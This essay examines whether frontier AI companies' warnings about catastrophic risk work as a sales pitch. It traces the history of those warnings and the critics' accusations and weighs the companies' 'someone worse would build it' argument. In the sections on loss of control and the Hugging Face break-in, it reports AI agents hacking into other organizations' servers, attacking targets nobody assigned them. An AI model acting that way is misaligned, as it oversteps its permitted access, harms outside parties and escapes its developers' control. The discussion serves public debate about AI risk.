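# AI developers who warn of the dangers they are building: the "hype and rescue" pattern

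## The companies, their warnings and the accusation

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and the heads of several say it could lead to catastrophe. They also say they are the right people to build it because they take the danger seriously. The label "hype and rescue" refers to this combination of claims. Critics call it a sales pitch, or a bid for rules that would favor these companies. Defenders reply that the warnings are sincere and predate the companies, and that events have begun to support them.

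### Who builds, and who warns

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model is the trained software behind a product such as ChatGPT, and "general-purpose" means one model can write code, answer a medical question and operate a web browser. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing hardware, so there are few such companies.

The loudest warnings come from three AI developers. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began as a non-profit in December 2015. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. Google DeepMind grew out of a London company that Demis Hassabis and two partners founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, belongs with them at least on the basis of Musk's own statements, since he has called AI a threat to human survival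 for more than a decade.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is not one of the companies that warn. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid. In September 2026 he argued that competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, talks mostly about open models and European independence. The main Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have run no comparable campaign of warnings. Meta, Mistral and the Chinese firms have also released many models with open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run or alter it. Strict rules on dangerous models would seriously hamper this way of doing business.

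The AI industry as a whole does not warn of doom. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the AI chips, wants AI companies to "run as fast as they can". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI showing up. Anyone who explains the warnings as salesmanship has to explain why so many executives who are good at selling don't give them. The reason may be that a lab that depends on trust needs a different pitch from a company that sells chips.

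### Four dangers

The warnings cover several dangers, and the evidence for each is very different.

The most concrete danger is misuse, in which a person with bad intentions uses the AI to, say, break into computers or design a pathogen. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. The year before, the company reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to target about 30 companies and government agencies. Both disclosures come from the company itself, a recurring difficulty with this subject.

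Loss of control means that an AI does something nobody asked of it and people cannot stop or correct it. There have been small cases of this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organizations during testing, and Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so it is arguable how far the systems escaped control and how far their makers made it possible.

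Extinction would come from these same two dangers in their most extreme form. In the doomsday scenarios ABC News describes, either a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that improves itself comes to control people, or a rogue state or criminal group uses AI to kill on a vast scale. The broader term "existential risk" covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Unlike hacking, these outcomes have no past cases, so the argument rests on what much more capable systems would do.

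Amodei also lists mass job loss among the serious risks, calling it "economic disruption". Of all the warnings, this one is closest to an advertisement, because it requires only that the product work as well as its makers hope, without any misuse or malfunction.

### Older than the companies

As ABC News recalls, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would one day be in charge of people. By 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own goals and that nobody would be able to stop them. In 1965 Turing's wartime codebreaking colleague I. J. Good described a machine clever enough to design a cleverer one, which would design a cleverer one still. AI companies now call this recursive self-improvement, and their current warnings center on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these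 arguments to a wide audience.

Some of today's executives were writing about AI's dangers or working on them before they had a frontier company to promote. In February 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was founded ten months later. Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

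These dates rule out the crudest version of the accusation, that a marketing department invented the danger. A subtler version could still be true. A company can adopt an old, sincere fear because it has become useful, and a founder can keep repeating for profit what he first said out of conviction.

### One sentence in May 2023

On May 30, 2023, people from across the AI industry joined in a 22-word statement released by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

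Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technique underlying current AI. Other signers include Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief technology officer, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft's Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, and two co-founders of xAI. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed, and its notable signers from China were professors. Yann LeCun, the third Turing Award winner and then the head of Meta's AI research, did not sign either.

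Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told him that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. Hendrycks had kept the text short so that people who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could still sign it.

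Two months before the extinction statement, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Musk, had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few people at the leading labs signed that letter, which would have delayed the labs' work by six months. Their chief executives did sign the extinction statement, which was so brief that it asked nothing specific of anybody. They did have a reason for not supporting a pause, though. Amodei still thinks that one in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

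The warnings then softened for a while, at least at OpenAI. In early 2024 Amodei still put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that figure alongside Altman's milder view that AI would probably be great but needed care. Altman's September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, did not mention extinction. A month later Amodei published a long essay on how good the future might be. He returned to the risks in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), where he also rejected "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about it.

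### The autumn of 2026

The second major wave of warnings came in September 2026. Early in the month, Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and publicly called for a pause. On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked targets that nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

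He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, whatever its rivals did.

His rivals mostly agreed with him, which is rare. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Musk's company sells Anthropic a great deal of data center capacity, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and also promised access for evaluators. Hassabis backed the call too, according to 张 (2026) in *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天，科技巨头们是来真的吗？*. Huang and Zuckerberg did not. Zuckerberg said it was up to each company to make its own technology safe, which ABC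 News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) treats as a break with the others. The division between companies that warn and companies that don't had hardly changed in three years.

### An accusation from several sides

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) opens with the question "What do they have to gain?" People who agree on almost nothing else have been asking it too.

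The best-known answer comes from critics of corporate power. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, sees the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She told the BBC, in remarks repeated in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) from the university's Tech Policy Lab, that the companies point at a machine that might destroy humanity to distract people from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. The Canadian technology critic Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that tales of rogue agents win press coverage and impress potential investors, and that the environmental damage the companies do is the greater threat. Serazio (2026) makes the commercial point in the title of *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Sarah Shoker, who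 used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, is harder to dismiss as an outsider. She told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried, that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers, such as military systems that already help to kill people.

A second group of critics fears that the warnings will be used to restrict open-source AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models and were stoking fear of extinction to get rules against them. In autumn 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulators. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's 2026 essay as a case for stopping open source and concentrating power "with Anthropic". These critics also have interests at stake. LeCun made his accusation while working for Meta, which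 was giving its models away.

The Republican senators Ted Cruz and JD Vance had taken up a version of this argument by 2024. In September 2026 President Donald Trump went much further, calling the warnings a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). David Sacks, his adviser on AI, blames the warnings on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI.

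Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against overpriced markets, made most of the financial case in one post, which 张 summarizes. Burry argued that language models are not really AI, so there is nothing to slow down, and that competitors are catching up, so a slowdown favors whoever is ahead. He also argued that a company about to sell shares needs hype, that "we are so powerful that we may be dangerous" is hype, and that talk of caution gives cover for growth that is slowing anyway. Altman had already said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety. That fits Burry's last point and an honest worry about safety equally well, so it is weak evidence for either.

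The accusers contradict one another. Burry thinks the technology is too weak to be dangerous, while Shoker thinks it is already dangerous, but in ways other than those the companies warn about. Ng and LeCun say the companies want regulation because it would protect them. Trump asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. The companies' defenders make nearly the same point, but they treat it as a sign of good faith, while he treated it as grounds for suspicion. The critics are therefore making several different accusations, and evidence for one can count against another, though their disagreement does not clear the companies.

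### What the companies say

Anthropic has published the fullest reply. Amodei writes that his company informs the public about risks even when this "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. A careful company, in his view, can show that safety and commercial success go together and so lead its competitors to follow. He calls this strategy, which includes warning the public, a "race to the top". In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and that detailed public analysis of the risks improves society's oversight, which implies that a developer that kept quiet would deserve more distrust than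 one that issued warnings.

OpenAI says less about its motives and points to its conduct. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that people want safe AI, which "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the company wanted to work with the government to keep the technology from going wrong.

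Those statements could all be true, but they are also what a company would say to improve its public image. Whether the warnings are true is a separate question from why the companies make them, and people on both sides tend to answer one and think they have answered the other. A company can profit from an accurate warning or sincerely believe a mistaken one.

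## What the pattern is and what it is not

Outsiders can check what a company builds, says, offers and earns. They can't check what its chief executive privately believes. A workable definition of the hype and rescue pattern therefore sticks to things people can observe. A speaker fits the pattern if it

1. contributes to a danger,
2. stresses in public how great the danger is,
3. offers itself as the protector, and
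4. gains if people believe it.

"Hype and rescue" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The word "hype" is a little unfair, because none of the four conditions requires exaggeration. A company that built something dangerous, described the danger accurately and made money from the remedy would fit. The gain can also be recruits, status or influence over the rules.

Intent is deliberately not on the list, because some of the harshest critics of the warnings accept that the people issuing them mean what they say. The science writer Philip Ball thinks that claims of AI doom are more than a cynical marketing ploy, and that many who make them "seem genuinely to believe them" (Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*). Seymour (2026), in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, also accepts that the Anthropic researchers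 he attacks are sincere. A definition that required cynicism would exclude the people these critics are writing about. People can also talk themselves into beliefs that suit them, so even a speaker's own report of a pure motive would be weak evidence of one.

Anthropic and OpenAI clearly meet the first three conditions. They build frontier models, their chief executives warn about the dangers of those models, and both companies present their own care as part of the solution. It is less clear whether they benefit from the warnings on balance, since frightened customers and strict regulators could cost them more than the attention brings in.

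### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, complained that too many critics of technology believed the advertising. When a start-up promised that self-driving cars or genetic engineering would transform society, these critics accepted the claim and objected only that the transformation would be bad, "as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". Vinsel included academics who won grants to study the risks of one "emerging technology" after another. He named the habit criti-hype, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw reproduces the key passages in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* and adds that he has met the same habit in debates about online courses, crypto and now AI.

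The critics Vinsel describes built nothing and offered no rescue, and often somebody else benefited from their criticism. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* cites the writer Joseph Bernstein's argument that people who blamed Brexit and Trump's 2016 victory on targeted disinformation were supporting Facebook's sales pitch, because Facebook sells advertisers the power to persuade.

Vinsel used "criti-hype" to accuse critics of being gullible, but the word has since been applied to the people selling the technology. The page for Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, describes stories of ruinous technology as what people tell you "when they're selling something". Seymour uses "criti-hype" for an industry's claim that its own product could wipe out humanity. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign Pull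 the Plug, accuses sellers of being sly, defining the term as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Both senses assume that the claims are inflated, so calling a claim criti-hype doesn't help establish whether it is.

### Fear, uncertainty and doubt

Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer who left IBM to found a competitor, accused IBM of using "fear, uncertainty and doubt", or FUD, to sell its products. *FUD*, an entry in the Jargon File, a programmers' glossary, says IBM's salespeople hinted that customers who stayed would do well and that competitors' machines were a risky choice. People usually date Amdahl's quotation to the mid-1970s. In *fud*, a note on the word's history, O'Toole (2026) could not say where the quotation first appeared, but found Amdahl using the phrase against IBM in a trade paper of March 1979.

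FUD in Amdahl's sense is about a competitor's product. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that AI developers use the same strategy in a new form when they warn about their own products. On this account, their goal is to show that only they are fit to lead the safe design, use and even regulation of the technology.

A developer's warning that AI is dangerous covers every company's AI, but if the developer adds that it is unusually careful, customers are left worrying about its competitors. This advantage doesn't explain everything the companies disclose, however. When Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into three organizations, it gave customers a reason to worry about Anthropic.

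### The protection racket

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) describes a racketeer as someone who "produces both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". Charles Tilly thought governments often charged their citizens for protection from wars the governments themselves had provoked. He called this a racket if the threat was either imaginary or a consequence of the government's own activities.

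A racket is the closest comparison to this pattern. Critics who use it should decide whether they mean that a company is creating a real danger or has invented one, because the first kind of company should be stopped and the second ignored.

The pattern also differs from a protection racket. A mobster picks his victims and can call off the arson, whereas no AI company threatens to harm people who don't subscribe. The companies also say the danger would remain if any one of them stopped, because their rivals would carry on. They mostly charge for the product, not for protection from it. The closest they come to offering protection is Project Glasswing, a consortium Anthropic set up to prepare the cybersecurity industry for attacks that its own model could make possible. Kherroubi Garcia describes it as getting the industry ready for a threat that Anthropic will eventually unleash.

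### Safetywashing and ordinary warnings

Safetywashing, a word modeled on greenwashing, means presenting work or conduct as improving safety when it does little or nothing for safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing* how this can happen in research. They combined the results of 26 chat models on tests of general ability (mathematics, medical exams, common sense) into a single capability score for each model. They then checked how closely it tracked the models' scores on tests that researchers use to measure safety. Many of the safety scores tracked it closely. For MT-Bench, a conversation test of whether a chatbot's answers suit human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two American college entrance exams, are meant to measure the same thing and correlate at 81.5%. A company could therefore train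 a bigger model, get a higher "safety" score and announce progress on safety.

Safetywashing concerns only the rescue half of the pattern. A company can do it without mentioning catastrophe, and a company that warns loudly may be doing excellent safety work. Safetywashing is also hard to prove. A commenter on *beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that anyone can look at a firm's carbon emissions, while nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety.

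Ordinary product warnings do not fit the pattern, because they don't describe a threat to civilization or present the maker as the right one to control it. A chainsaw maker creates a danger and warns about it in print, but it tells buyers to protect themselves by wearing goggles, and it benefits mainly by avoiding lawsuits. The notice under a chatbot that it can make mistakes is the same kind of warning.

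### Six hard cases

| Case | Adds to the danger | Stresses it in public | Offers itself as protector | Gains from being believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus vendor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drug maker that widens a disease's definition | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physicist who builds a bomb, then campaigns for arms control | Yes | Yes | No | A little |
| Researcher who quits to warn | Yes, in the past | Yes | No | Perhaps |
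| Campaigner who never built AI | No | Yes | No | Somewhat |
| Company that builds and stays silent | Yes | No | No | No |

An antivirus vendor that doesn't write viruses falls outside the pattern. In Tilly's terms, it is a "legitimate protector", someone who provides needed protection but has little control over the danger. It may still exaggerate the danger to sell subscriptions, so exaggerating for profit isn't enough to fit the pattern.

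The drug maker is a harder case. Suppose a company sells a pill for high blood pressure and campaigns to lower the reading at which doctors diagnose it. More people are then diagnosed and buy the pill, but nobody's blood pressure has risen. The company falls outside the pattern because it has made the danger look bigger without adding to it. The same would be true of frontier AI developers if their systems were harmless.

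Several veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, later campaigned for arms control. They recommended agreements between governments, from which they gained little beyond reputation. They would have fit the "hype and rescue" pattern if they had proposed that their own laboratory keep all the bombs.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic helped set off the alarm of September 2026, had worked at both companies he accused of "gambling with our lives". He became famous, but he gave up his job and didn't offer to protect anyone from the danger. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, backed him up within days. Hubinger put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct in the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying to prevent this but hadn't solved the problem. Because he represents his employer, Hubinger fits the pattern much more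 closely than Coxon does. Their claims are nearly identical, and neither is more likely to be true.

Campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sell books, but they want to stop the race to superintelligence rather than run it better. Critics sometimes group them with the industry. Kherroubi Garcia quotes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause alongside statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, as though it were part of the same corporate strategy. But few people at the leading labs signed it.

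A company that never warns about the dangers of its models does not fit the pattern, even though its models may be just as dangerous as those of a company that warns. This is a good reason not to treat the pattern as a measure of blame.

### The charge in five premises

The four conditions only describe conduct. The accusation adds that the company exaggerates, that people fall for it, and that the gain is the reason for the warning. A version of it appeared in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) one day after the extinction statement. Salon noted that some of the signers were pursuing profits from the very products the statement warned about. In full, the argument goes like this:

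1. The company adds to the danger it warns about.
2. It overstates that danger.
3. The warning persuades people.
4. The company gains from persuading them.
5. That gain is why it warns.

Therefore, the warning is a sales pitch, and the public should not treat it as candid testimony.

The first two premises are in tension, because the company can't be adding to a danger that is wholly imaginary. A consistent critic has to say either that the company exaggerates a real danger or that the real dangers are different ones. Ball takes the second position. He thinks AI's dangers are "real and present" and lists fraud, deepfakes and copyright violation among them.

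Seymour makes the most ambitious argument that the dangers are overstated. In the classic story of AI takeover, a system acquires a goal that nobody intended, then pursues self-preservation and power as a means to it. He objects that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. Researchers may speak of its "goals" because this predicts its behavior well, but such a goal is only a regularity they have observed. The doomsday story treats it as a real cause that can produce further goals. He thinks criti-hype exploits this mistake.

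The distinction is fair, but it doesn't give Seymour's argument enough support. Safety depends on what a system does when people give it tools and leave it running. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets nobody had given them, whether or not they had goals in any deep sense. His argument would succeed if the regularities always stayed within what the engineers intended, but they have not always done so.

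The best source on persuasion is Ball's October 2026 essay for *Prospect*, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the public was ready to be persuaded because stories about intelligent machines have a long history, political culture has few means of questioning technologists, and Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations lie beyond ordinary understanding. People who accept that myth will readily believe that AI is dangerous and that the geniuses know best. His example is a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball shows convincingly that journalists ask too few questions. He also thinks that the technologists have come to believe their own myth, which makes deliberate deception less likely.

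Seymour's article presents the companies' gain as investment, because a machine that could destroy everyone sounds worth a large share of society's resources. Kherroubi Garcia puts more weight on authority, since a frightened public may let the companies protect it from the tools they make. Regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the industry, would be another gain.

The case is weakest on motive. Kherroubi Garcia argues that because big technology companies exist to accumulate wealth, people should not see the warnings as "anything but a way to manufacture public trust". But that motive would explain any statement by any company, and Nvidia, which also exists to accumulate wealth, issues no such warnings. The same column includes an example with much better evidence. When the software company Caldera accused Microsoft of using FUD against a competing operating system, internal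 memos showed Bill Gates and other executives admitting that the competitor's product was superior. Microsoft settled for an estimated $275 million. For the AI companies, Kherroubi Garcia quotes only public announcements.

The conclusion depends heavily on this premise, because the other four could all be true of a sincere company. It could exaggerate out of fear, convince people and grow rich. Because Seymour and Ball grant that particular people are sincere, they are better placed to defend the weaker conclusion that the warnings work as a sales pitch whatever anyone intends. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who says claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for the real dangers "whether intentionally or not".

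### Why the danger could be real anyway

Some critics also say that the danger isn't real. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode argues that doomsday scenarios exist to spook lawmakers into passing terrible laws, and that AI is not going to hunt humanity to extinction. He may be right about both, but the first claim is not evidence for the second, and the five premises together don't establish the second either.

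The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false from where it came from. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this point to AI in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, arguing that whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real. They accept that the profit motive gives the public some slight evidence about how far to trust chief executives, but say that learning about the danger requires looking at the technology. They have a book to sell on the subject, but by their own reasoning that doesn't count against their argument.

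The premise about overstatement does concern the danger itself, but an overstated danger can still be enormous. If Hubinger's figure of 10% is ten times too high, the chance of human extinction within a decade is still 1%. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected toll of 80 million deaths, more than most estimates for the Second World War.

A bad motive makes a warning weaker evidence. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, a listener who already thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe should stay at 10%, not drop to zero. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not, would be 1. If the company had a 90% chance of warning about a real danger and a 60% chance of warning about a false one, the ratio would be 1.5, and the listener's odds would rise from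 1:9 to 1.5:9, or about 14%.

The warning is evidence against the danger only if the company is more likely to warn when its product is safe than when it isn't. This could be true, since the maker of a deadly product has good reason to keep quiet about it, but it needs a separate argument. The five premises explain why a company might warn of a small danger, but they give no reason to think it would keep quiet about a large one.

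Many people both distrust the companies and fear the technology. Eight days before *Jacobin* published Seymour's article, it ran *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Lovely, 2026), which treats the risks as real and calls for taking on the industry's concentrated power. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) tells readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. *Current Affairs* published a piece whose title states its position, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Even Jones, who accuses the industry of crying wolf, calls the existential threat "very real" and mentions rogue AI building bioweapons.

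A speaker's motive matters most when the public has only the speaker's word. Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his number, which struck Ball as "plucked out of thin air". Readers who distrust Anthropic can reasonably give such a number little weight until someone explains how it was reached. The Hugging Face break-in is different because it happened on another company's servers, and that company could contradict a false account. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who disputes the popular story that an AI went rogue. She points to the disabled guardrails and to a route to the internet that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left open. Whether these details make the episode less alarming depends on how the test worked and what the model did, and OpenAI's reasons for publicizing it don't change either.

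## Why build what you warn against? The argument that someone worse would

The companies hardly dispute that they add to the danger they warn about. In January 2026 Amodei listed AI companies among the risks, just after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say, as Axios reported. But the companies do dispute that they make the world more dangerous on balance. A company can build dangerous models and still lower the total risk if others would have built worse ones in its absence. The founders of nearly every company that warns of the danger have believed this about their own company.

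### Each founder's dangerous predecessor

DeepMind, founded in 2010, was the first of these developers, so it had no earlier one to improve on. One of its founders, Shane Legg, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board.

This did not reassure Elon Musk, who had put money into DeepMind. He has since said in interviews that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, called him a "speciesist" for worrying about what would happen to humans. Dahlgren's *From the AI company storybook* traces the founding of OpenAI to Musk's concern about Google's purchase of DeepMind. In its launch announcement in December 2015, OpenAI said the world would need a leading lab that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", apparently alluding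 to Google without naming it.

By 2020 OpenAI had a profit-making arm and a billion dollars from Microsoft, and some of its senior researchers had lost confidence in it. They left and started Anthropic in 2021, promising to put safety first. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical history on the Effective Altruism Forum, says they left after "a bitter dispute with their executives". Anthropic's founders were more tactful than Musk, explaining in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that they had started the company because AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and they weren't "confident it will go well".

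Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In February 2023 he complained that OpenAI, which he had meant as a counterweight to Google, had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company". On March 9 he registered a new company, xAI, in Nevada. About two weeks later, an open letter he signed called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He announced xAI in July, before the six months would have ended.

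A suspicious reader will say that Musk wanted to hold back xAI's competitors. The letter's terms fit this, since xAI had nothing close to GPT-4 and could have used the pause to catch up. When he launched xAI, Musk said that he would have paused advanced AI if he could, but that a pause looked unrealistic, so he would try to build a good AI. He may have been sincere and still have wanted the competitive advantage.

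Others have followed, including Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, promising to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. Each of these founders may have been right to fear that the company they were reacting to was reckless, but together they created a race between several developers.

### The argument, step by step

There is a short statement of the reasoning in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document in which the company describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather see "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than leave the lead to developers who care less about safety. Spelled out, the argument is:

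1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not we build it.
2. The companies in the lead have a large say in how safe it is.
3. We are more careful than whoever would take our place.
4. Therefore, the total risk is lower if we build.

The conclusion follows only if the company's good influence outweighs the time lost because it joined the race. A careful company could lead the race and still raise the risk by making everyone move faster. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" here, because his strategy works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a 2023 forum post about the company's statement of its views, liked much of it but thought the most important disagreements were about how likely Anthropic was to speed up the race and how bad that would be.

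### Is it coming anyway?

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". By November he was calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would carry on. His position had some support in American politics. When reporters asked President Trump in September whether the industry should slow down, he said "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

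If Anthropic closed tomorrow, somebody else would almost certainly build what it was going to build. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that the American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". But even if one company stopping alone would make little difference, it doesn't follow that they couldn't all stop together.

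Telling people that AI is inevitable also helps to make it so. Investors put in money, engineers take the jobs, and legislators don't bother to draft a pause that nobody thinks could work. Dahlgren adds that the belief gives a company an excuse to move as fast as it can, even if safety suffers, because otherwise "the bad guys" might get there first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Amodei of "narrowing the window of potential actions". This is a fair complaint, because as the head of a leading lab Amodei has some influence over whether the pause he calls infeasible happens.

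The reply is that a founder has to take other people's behavior as given. In 2021 a few researchers leaving OpenAI could choose whether to compete with Google, but they couldn't stop it. I find this much less convincing for Anthropic now that rivals copy its policies and its chief executive's essays make headlines around the world. A company with enough influence to change how everyone builds AI probably has some influence over how fast they build it, too, so Anthropic weakens its claim to be helpless about the pace when it emphasizes its power to lead.

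### Pulling rivals up, and pulling them along

Amodei's evidence that a careful leader improves the others comes largely from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Safety policies spread too. According to TIME's profile *Dario Amodei*, Anthropic was the first lab to commit to building safety measures in proportion to a new model's risks before training it, and OpenAI and DeepMind later made similar commitments. This partly answers Matuschak's complaint, in a set of notes titled *Anthropic*, that the company had never explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, but it doesn't show that the policies held once they became expensive.

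Competitors also copy each other's speed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red". A few months later, when Microsoft had just put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". OpenAI's founders had wanted a safer alternative to Google, but their company pushed Google to move faster. Safety practices probably spread more slowly than haste, because a company that ignores a rival's popular product loses customers within months, while one that ignores a rival's good safety practice may lose a few recruits.

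### More careful than whom?

Every company that enters the field can say it is more careful than the others. That doesn't prove any particular company wrong, since one of them has to be the most careful. But people who expect to handle AI badly don't start AI companies, so founders are poor judges of whether theirs is the most careful.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the general problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many groups could each take a harmful step alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Suppose ten groups are each considering whether to start a lab that would make the world less safe, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

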